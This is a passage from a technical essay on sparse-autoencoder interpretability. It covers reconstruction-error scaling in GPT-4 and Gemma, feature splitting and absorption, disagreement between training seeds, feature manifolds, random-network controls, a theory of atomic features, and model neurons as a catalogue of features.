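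Effective compute is a fairer measure than loss recovered, but it doesn't measure coverage. If a missing feature raises the loss by 5 nats each time its concept comes up, and the concept comes up once in a million tokens, the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats, which is too little to notice. An effective share of 10% also doesn't mean that the dictionary contains 10% of the features. It might contain a much smaller share, because a model can predict most ordinary text with a small part of its features.

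### The scaling law for GPT-4

The OpenAI team trained its dictionary on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The dictionary used TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token. TopK needs no penalty on latent activity, so it avoids the shrinkage such a penalty causes. Only 7% of the latents were dead, against about 65% in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. To keep latents from dying, the team set the encoder's starting weights to match the decoder's and added a loss term that trained dead latents to rebuild what the live ones had missed. In tests without these measures, up to 90% of latents died.

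The number of training tokens needed also grew more slowly than the number of latents, roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Compute therefore grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 1.65 instead of the square. Gao and colleagues expected this trend to break at some size, because otherwise each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

They then fitted the reconstruction error to the number of latents $n$ and the number active at once, $k$:

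$$\mathrm{FVU} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't contain $n$, so under this formula no dictionary is large enough to remove it. With numbers substituted, the formula gives the following percentages of unexplained variance.

| Active latents per token | 100,000 latents | 16 million | 1 billion | No limit |
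|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 43% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| 128 | 35% | 23% | 20% | 18% |
| 512 | 28% | 19% | 17% | 16% |

The fit is based on dictionaries much smaller than 16 million latents, so the later columns are extrapolations. A separate fit of error against the compute used to train the dictionary has a floor of only 9%. Under that fit, a dictionary trained with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would leave 24% of the variance unexplained, and one trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still leave 15%. Both fits have a floor, but they don't establish its level.

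Gao and colleagues were unsure whether the reconstruction error should have a floor. They suggested that one might exist because the activations could contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. Missing noise would be harmless, but missing other structure might not be.

Raising $k$ easily reduces the error, but a reconstruction with more active latents is harder to interpret, and the task becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the width of the residual stream. Unlimited latents would also make the task trivial, because the dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation and use only one at a time. This would eliminate the error but give no insight into the model. The team therefore also tested whether short explanations could replace the latents.

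This was a cheap version of the test that Bricken and colleagues had costed but not run. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the OpenAI team described each latent by short patterns of tokens with wildcards, predicted its activity from those patterns alone, and ran the model with the predicted activity. In the best case, the model did better than a table of which word tends to follow which. The patterns therefore explained some of what the dictionary had rebuilt, but not most of it. Token patterns are a crude way to describe latents, so better descriptions would presumably explain more. The team also reported that many latents, especially those for GPT-4, did not yet respond to a single clear thing.

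High scores for individual latents also deserve some suspicion. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

### What is in the error?

If the error consisted only of rare features that the dictionary had not yet learned, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. To find out, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, mostly in Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used linear regression to find the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation, which splits the activation into three parts:

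$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + \text{nonlinear error}$$

It makes sense that a linear map would pick up missing features. If the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is nearly at right angles to the others, the feature's contribution is missing from the reconstruction, and projecting the activation onto that direction recovers it. A linear map cannot recover error that comes from choosing the wrong latents, or structure that isn't a sum of directions (features that form curves may be one example).

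The matrix typically predicted about half of the variance in the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary and layer. The *size* of the error was easier to predict, with linear maps explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active latents did. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, with about 60 latents active, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fits the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as $\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$, where $W$ is the number of latents in the dictionary. The nonlinear part is 0.122. The shares of variance are as follows.

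| Latents | Total unexplained | Still shrinking with size | Linear, but not shrinking | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| No limit | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

Making the dictionary 64 times larger removes almost three quarters of the unexplained variance that size can remove, but less than a third of the total unexplained variance. On this fit, a million latents already capture most of the variance that a dictionary of this kind ever will at that layer. They may not include most of the features, though. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a vast number of rare features would still be missing, and together they could account for very little variance.

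To test whether the nonlinear part of the error is really different or just a leftover from the regression, Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but the size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation, which is further evidence that it contains fewer ordinary features. Both parts raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't just harmless noise.

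The autoencoder itself may cause some of the nonlinear error, since that error is partly a function of the reconstruction. But when the researchers replaced the encoder with a stronger search, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. So the encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause, although the dictionary's directions could be. Dictionaries for earlier parts of the network helped somewhat more and could predict up to about 10% of the total error.

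The case against relying on size alone is fairly strong, but it doesn't prove a permanent limit. The nonlinear error stayed constant at middle layers as dictionaries grew, but the claim that it would stay constant beyond the largest dictionary tested is an extrapolation. At some other layers the error appeared to shrink with size, though the data were sparse. A different kind of dictionary might also capture what sparse autoencoders miss.

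### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have published dictionaries for many more models, but most individual dictionaries have been smaller than the one for GPT-4. The largest in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million latents, for models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its widest dictionaries, for models with 30 billion and 35 billion parameters, have about 128,000 latents, and those for a 27-billion-parameter model have about 80,000 at each layer. Almost none of these latents are dead.

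*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches its total by counting latents across many dictionaries, each with only about 16,000 or 65,000. The dictionaries cover Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model has 28 layers with three dictionary locations in each, which makes 84 dictionaries, or 5.5 million latents at the larger dictionary size. Many of these latents are probably the same feature at successive layers, as Google DeepMind found when it joined dictionaries together.

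He and colleagues found that variance explained and added loss don't always improve together. In the smallest model, allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 reduced the added loss but hardly changed the variance explained. Reconstruction worked well in the first two layers, got markedly worse in the next few, and then gradually improved. A larger dictionary didn't always help. For attention outputs, the 65,000-latent dictionaries recovered the model's performance less consistently than the 16,000-latent ones.

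Attention outputs were also the hardest place to preserve Qwen3's predictions. But in Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found that dictionaries for the residual stream added the most loss, although the variance explained was similar everywhere. They fine-tuned a few dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, which addresses this mismatch.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss figures for nine open models, all measured on short passages of about 70 tokens. The table shows the six largest models. For the last column, the researchers took out the single direction in which the activations vary most, handled it separately from the dictionary, and then put it back.

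| Model | Parameters | Loss of the intact model (nats) | Added by the dictionary | Added with one direction handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 billion | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
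| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |

The Pythia models allow a rough check on effective compute without assuming a curve that relates loss to compute, because they all trained on the same text and their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. With its dictionary in place, the 6.9-billion-parameter model has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the intact 1.4-billion-parameter model, so using the dictionary is equivalent to losing about four fifths of the larger model's training compute. Gemma-2-9B does better, losing about a third of its lead over Gemma-2-2B.

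In Qwen-2.5-7B, handling one direction separately removed 44% of the added loss. So much of the added loss there came from a few enormous activation values that the dictionary reproduced badly, rather than from thousands of missing concepts. That problem is easy to fix, but the same fix removed only about 3% of the added loss in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

All these figures come from replacing activations with their reconstructions, without adding back the error. Tracing a behaviour through a whole model takes dictionaries at many layers, and their errors can build up. *Qwen-Scope* and similar suites supply the dictionaries, but researchers who trace circuits often add the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used dictionaries at all 26 layers of a model, with 425,984 latents in total, and added each layer's error as a fixed quantity to keep the outputs exactly the same. This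 is a sensible way to study the latents, but part of the computation then passes through vectors that nobody has explained. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusts the model to suit the dictionary. This improves the fit, but the dictionary then describes a slightly different model.

### Do these results apply to frontier models?

Even the largest dictionaries will probably leave part of a frontier model uncaptured, as they did in GPT-4 and Gemma 2, which different research teams studied using different encoder designs. The percentages measured in those two models probably won't hold for frontier models in general, and there are several signs that frontier models are harder to capture.

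Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error with 32 latents active at a time, and their error fell more slowly as dictionaries grew. A dictionary of 16 million latents would therefore probably do worse on a larger successor than on GPT-4. Better training methods could make up for some of this, and developers may have better unpublished dictionaries.

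Larger models also need more data to train their dictionaries. The interpretability company Goodfire says in *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* that tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful dictionary for a small model, but that large models need richer data because they encode more concepts and finer distinctions. Goodfire has nevertheless released dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and reasons at length before it answers. Early experiments suggested that R1 was qualitatively different internally from models that don't reason this way, and the team needed new methods to steer it. Results from ordinary chat models may therefore be a poor guide to the reasoning models that now make up the frontier.

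How much a dictionary appears to capture also depends on the test text. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens and acknowledged that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because earlier work had found that dictionaries rebuild early tokens more easily. If that holds generally, measurements on short passages overstate how much the dictionaries capture. Frontier models now work as agents on tasks that run to many thousands of tokens, and a low error on short stretches of web text is weak evidence of how much a dictionary captures on such tasks.

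## Is there a single correct list of features to find?

A dictionary can contain 60% of a model's features only if the model has a definite set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for such a set. It must be unique, so that different teams arrive at the same units, complete, and atomic, so that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. A model's neurons are the same for everyone who examines it, but latents are produced by training and could depend on the dictionary's size, its settings or chance. Ordinary dictionaries fail all three conditions to some degree. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the dictionaries or in the idea of a single correct list.

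### One San Francisco latent becomes eleven

Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their dictionary of 1 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. They found two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million, each for something more specific. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and it makes the number of features depend on the size of the dictionary. This needn't be a serious problem if the eleven latents divide up what the one latent covered, because a researcher can then choose whichever level of detail suits the task.

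Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries add some new latents but also seem to combine existing ones. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the stitched dictionary was representing the same thing twice. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing like it. That was one of 657 latents without a close counterpart, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. But some of the other latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary and looked like combinations of them.

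This happens because a larger dictionary can get a better training loss by moving away from the basic units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and every object has one of each. Six latents can describe all the objects, with two active at a time. If "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination. Its "blue square" latent points halfway between the two directions and fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so it rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

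To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 units, on the directions of 49,152 latents. It represented each latent with about four units on average. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

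This is decent evidence that many latents aren't atomic, but the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. It also doesn't show what units the model itself uses. GPT-2 might have a separate Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie near those of "scientist" and "German". The study covered two small models and no very large dictionaries.

### The latent that doesn't fire on "short"

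Combination can also leave gaps in what a latent detects, which matters more for safety. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that track a word's first letter. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, they found one that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Yet it did not activate on the word "short", which the model can spell.

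On that word, a latent for "short" fired instead. This specific latent had *absorbed* the general one. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other latent. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction beforehand, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

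As with the blue square, one latent that carries both directions incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two, because every "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four made-up features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one fired only in the presence of another, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing wherever the narrower one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, and they found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary reduced absorption somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

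If a dictionary has one latent for deception and another for scam emails, the deception latent might not fire on scam emails. Someone who checked its description only against the examples where it fires would miss this gap, because those examples would include no scam emails.

### Same data, different seed

Two training runs can also disagree when the model, the data and the dictionary size are all the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their *seed*, which sets the random starting values of the weights. They then paired up the latents of two dictionaries so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner by its encoder and decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is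 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%.

Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries from nine seeds, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. If each run drew a different sample from one long list of features, and every feature were equally likely to turn up, each further dictionary would match 42% of the latents that were still unmatched. Only about 1% would be left after eight comparisons ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So either some features are much harder to find than others, or many latents aren't features of the model.

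Both are probably true. Latents that appeared under many seeds had better descriptions on average, which suggests that some of the unmatched ones are junk. But others were clear, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which someone who trained only one dictionary could have missed.

Dictionaries agreed less when they were larger or had more active latents per token, and more when they were trained for longer. Autoencoders with a penalty on activity, like the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, were more consistent than those using TopK. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trace part of the disagreement to latents whose encoder and decoder directions are almost unrelated. They changed the training so that the dot product of the two directions is always 1. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries more alike across seeds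 and left almost no dead latents. The test covered only two small models, but it shows that some of the disagreement comes from the training method.

### Ten latents, or one curve?

The discussion so far has assumed that a feature is a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, describes a case that fits this assumption poorly. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives tokens and not characters.

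In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team found ten latents that track this count, in a dictionary of 10 million. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. For most counts, two latents are active. The team then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The curve is a compromise between using 150 separate directions, which would take up too much space, and using a single direction, which wouldn't keep neighbouring counts far enough apart.

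The model uses this six-dimensional representation of the character count when breaking lines. In a prompt where the line was 42 characters long, the team replaced the representation of that count with the average for other counts. Changing only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A catalogue could defensibly have ten entries for this (the latents), one (the curve) or 150 (the counts). Interpolating between the ten latents rebuilds the curve quite closely, with slight kinks, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The latents helped them find the mechanism. They had started with probes but made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The curve made the mechanism simpler to state. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count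 until it lines up, at some offset, with the curve for the line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near. Described in latents, the same step is a complicated set of small interactions, and the team calls this extra burden a "complexity tax". But the curve was easy to find only because they already knew which quantity to plot.

Curves could also distort the size of a catalogue. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe a circle, but the loss kept falling as the autoencoder used more latents, each covering a shorter arc, and stopped improving only after dozens. In a large dictionary, those latents could have represented rarer features instead.

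They worked out when this becomes serious. Suppose the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found, $D$, grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller,

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

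With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary a thousand times larger finds only about 250 times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a curve, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents went to the curve.

That was a calculation of the best allocation, not a trained dictionary, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the points in their experiments also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped adding latents early. The character count is also mildly reassuring, because it took up ten latents out of 10 million. Gurnee and colleagues found the same family in dictionaries of other sizes, though with some splitting by line width. Still, the number of alive latents may be well above the number of distinct things they represent.

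### Plausible labels on a random network

A clear description that predicts when a latent fires may not show that the model has learned the corresponding feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. For each dictionary, a language model described 100 latents, and the descriptions were scored by how well they predicted where the latents fired.

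For the larger models, autoencoders scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. The autoencoders were trained normally, but the random networks had learned nothing. This is a different problem from the finding that autoencoders can score well even when they stay near their own random starting values.

The interpretable latents in a random network probably come from the text. The word "London" enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers preserve enough of the pattern for an autoencoder to find a London latent. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for every token with fresh noise at each occurrence, the scores dropped to near chance. The descriptions for the random networks accurately described the text rather than the networks.

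The dictionaries did differ in the variety of tokens their latents fired on, which the scores did not capture. In the random networks, most latents fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract features. The gap in scores was larger for the smallest models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets this beside similar results for probes, circuits and other methods. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain activity out of the standard analysis. The paper calls for every claim about a network to come with a comparison against networks that can't contain the mechanism in question. Suitable controls include:

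- the same architecture with random weights, or with only one block of layers randomised;
- the real activations after a random rotation;
- shuffled labels, for methods that use labels;
- partly trained versions of the same model.

Several of these take no more compute than running the model once, and twenty random versions are enough for a basic significance test. If the real network beats all twenty, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

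Controls can expose false findings, but they can't choose between two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this is the deeper problem, and that for most common questions in interpretability the evidence doesn't single out one answer. Researchers have to decide which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have, one explanation is objectively best, or several are tied. Someone can still believe in one true list of features, but they have to show that the evidence could identify it.

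### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) tries to do this from a single postulate, which makes the usual picture of features as directions exact. The model has a fixed set of $M$ *atoms*, where $M$ may be enormous, and its representation of any input is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the atom's strength. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any one input, where $K$ is small. The directions must also be spread out enough that two different sets of strengths, each using at most $K$ atoms, never give the same vector.

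Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for this description, which holds if the inputs are varied enough. Under that condition, no other exact description can use fewer active units per input. An exact description with a shorter list needs at least twice as many active units for some input, and one with the same length and the same number of active units is the same list in a different order. They also provide machine-checked versions of their proofs.

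They give the example of always seeing a tree next to a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would save space, but to describe a tree on its own, you would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would then have served you better.

The theorem depends on the condition about varied inputs, which requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes break this condition, because nothing is both blue and red, and "blue" and "square" always appear at full strength. That is why nine latents could do better than six. If blueness and squareness varied independently, a single "blue square" latent couldn't rebuild all the mixtures. So the theorem doesn't contradict Leask and colleagues. Whether there is a unique list depends on whether a model's real features are more like the coloured shapes or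 like the tree and the sidewalk.

The theorem is about perfect descriptions, and no real dictionary is perfect. For those, Peng and colleagues have what they call the *recovery principle*: a dictionary that is too small still finds real atoms, starting with the most common ones. With atoms in order of frequency, a dictionary of $m$ latents that gets close to the best possible loss will approximately recover atom $i$ whenever

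$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M),$$

where $p_i$ is the atom's frequency and $C$ is a constant. That is, the atom has to be common relative to *everything the dictionary has no room for*, taken together. The dictionary must also allow the right number of active latents. A related theorem covers atoms in a hierarchy, such as a parent that is present whenever one of its children is. Their directions are no longer strictly unique, but a dictionary can still learn when each of them is active.

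The theory can therefore explain the evidence on splitting and absorption. If the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", a dictionary with one latent learns a blend that fires for any pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately. On this account, the San Francisco latents are blends that share a San Francisco atom, and a dictionary with enough latents and a weaker sparsity penalty would separate these blends into their atoms.

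### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two *embedding models*, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search.

**Latents in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones.** About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by when they fire instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

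**Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap.** The team split the data in several ways, for example by separating sources built from Wikipedia from the rest. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of dictionaries. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was at most 15% and typically 1%.

**Broad features should coexist with narrow ones in large dictionaries.** The researchers looked for latents that track first letters, places and biological species at several levels of detail. On average, the dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents had the best latents at every level. Some broad features vanished and came back. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired on four groups of words in the Gemini model.

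| Latents in the dictionary | "ah-" | "ab-" | "ap-" | "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had absorbed most of the broad feature, much as "short" absorbed "starts with S" in Gemma. The broad feature was intact again in the largest dictionary.

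But the small dictionaries could use only 32 latents per text, while the largest could use 128. When the researchers let the small ones use as many as the largest, the dip disappeared. So the splitting was probably caused by too tight a limit on active latents, not by dictionary size. Raising the limit may therefore help avoid splitting, but the return of broad features is weaker evidence for what size alone can do. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, raising the limit also made reconstructions harder to interpret and made different seeds agree less. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting sparsity didn't eliminate absorption in language models, so it's not clear that raising the limit would work there.

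### How much of each case survives

The two sides differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Paulo and Belrose found 30% to 42% of latents shared across seeds, and Peng and colleagues found 26% to 59% shared across datasets, both with a threshold of 0.7. The first result is low compared with the 100% one might expect if there were a single correct list, and the second is high compared with the 1% from principal component analysis. Both comparisons are fair, because far more latents recur than chance would produce, but a large share don't recur.

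The instability of dictionaries doesn't prove that models lack definite features. The atomic theory explains how imperfect dictionaries could vary even if atoms exist, and better training removes some of the variation. But it's also not safe to assume that any current dictionary is part of the true list, or that making it bigger with the usual settings will bring it closer.

The theory is weakest for rare features, which a safety catalogue needs most. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the recovery principle guarantees grows like the square root of the dictionary's size, which is around 360 for 131,072 latents, ignoring the constant. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, as the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet suggests they might, the principle guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly as long as the full list. Simulated dictionaries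 did much better than this, so the guarantee probably understates what can be recovered, but the persistent latents in the real tests were also mostly the common ones.

It is too early to apply the 70% figure to a frontier chat model. An embedding model produces a single summary of a text, while a chat model's residual stream holds intermediate steps of a computation at every token, and Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. The random-network control would also be a stronger baseline than principal component analysis, because the structure of the text could make dictionaries agree even if the model had learned nothing. If dictionaries for a randomised embedding model overlapped just as much, the shared latents would be evidence about language rather than about the model.

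Curves are harder to catalogue. Peng and colleagues show that small groups of latents can trace out curves for dates and colours, and suggest that atoms with correlated strengths are enough to explain them. That may be right, but the character count can be described well in at least two ways, and we can't tell which description belongs in the catalogue from an experiment showing that the model uses the curve.

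A safety argument may not need a unique list of features, because two dictionaries could divide up the same activity differently and both include everything relevant to some dangerous behaviour. It does need some assurance that the dictionary in use isn't missing anything relevant to that behaviour. Besides reading a latent's description, researchers would have to check that the latent reappears under other seeds, outperforms a random-network control, and fires on the cases where it should.

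## Could a model's own neurons serve as the catalogue?

A model's neurons are the same for every team that studies it, while two teams that train dictionaries on it can end up with different lists. The number of neurons is also fixed, and cataloguing them requires no second network. There is no reconstruction error, because each MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus, in some models, a constant). Researchers moved to dictionaries anyway because they couldn't make sense of most neurons. In late 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

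### Counting the neurons of Qwen3-32B

Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's open models, has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 in total. These neurons are a little more complicated than the ReLU kind. Each one computes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$, using weights $g$ (the gate) and $u$, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

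The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that stays close to zero for negative inputs. If $g \cdot x = 3$ and $u \cdot x = 2$, the activation $a$ is about 5.7. If $u \cdot x$ is −2, $a$ is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. If $g \cdot x = -3$, $a$ is only about 0.3 in size, whether $u \cdot x$ is 2 or −2.

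A neuron's positive and negative activations can occur on quite different text, so researchers often describe them separately and call them the neuron's two *poles*. That makes about 3.3 million entries for Qwen3-32B. Describing them all would cost about $16,000 at half a cent each, the price of the cheap labelling method in the earlier dictionary estimate. If an AI agent used 500,000 tokens per pole to run experiments, the cost would be about $1.6 million. A person reading one description every five seconds would finish in a little over two years of full-time work.

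A neuron catalogue already exists for a smaller model. In 2024 the research lab Transluce released automatically generated descriptions of all the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

The cost stays manageable for much larger models. Each neuron has three sets of weights as wide as the residual stream, so a model with a trillion parameters and a width of 8,192 would have around 40 million neurons. Cheap labels for both poles of every neuron would cost about $400,000. Finding out what makes each neuron fire would still require running a lot of text through the model, but there would be nothing to train. Training a full set of dictionaries for such a model might take more compute than training the model itself.

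So a complete list of neurons is affordable. Whether it is any use depends on how much the descriptions explain.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 the evidence against using neurons as the catalogue looked strong. The median neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by the most generous measure. In 2022 Anthropic had tried changing the model instead, using a new activation function called SoLU. With SoLU, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of neurons, up from 35%. But the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* notes that the change may also have hidden other features, making them even harder to interpret.

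Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In InceptionV1, the old image classifier with the neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

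Cammarata also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This doesn't fit the explanation that neurons become polysemantic because a network runs out of room, since the smallest versions should then have been the most polysemantic. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that fired for both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

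Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to what the essay calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the mixture, but a catalogue that described the neuron only by what it first detected could still mislead someone searching it, because the description would omit what the neuron detected later.

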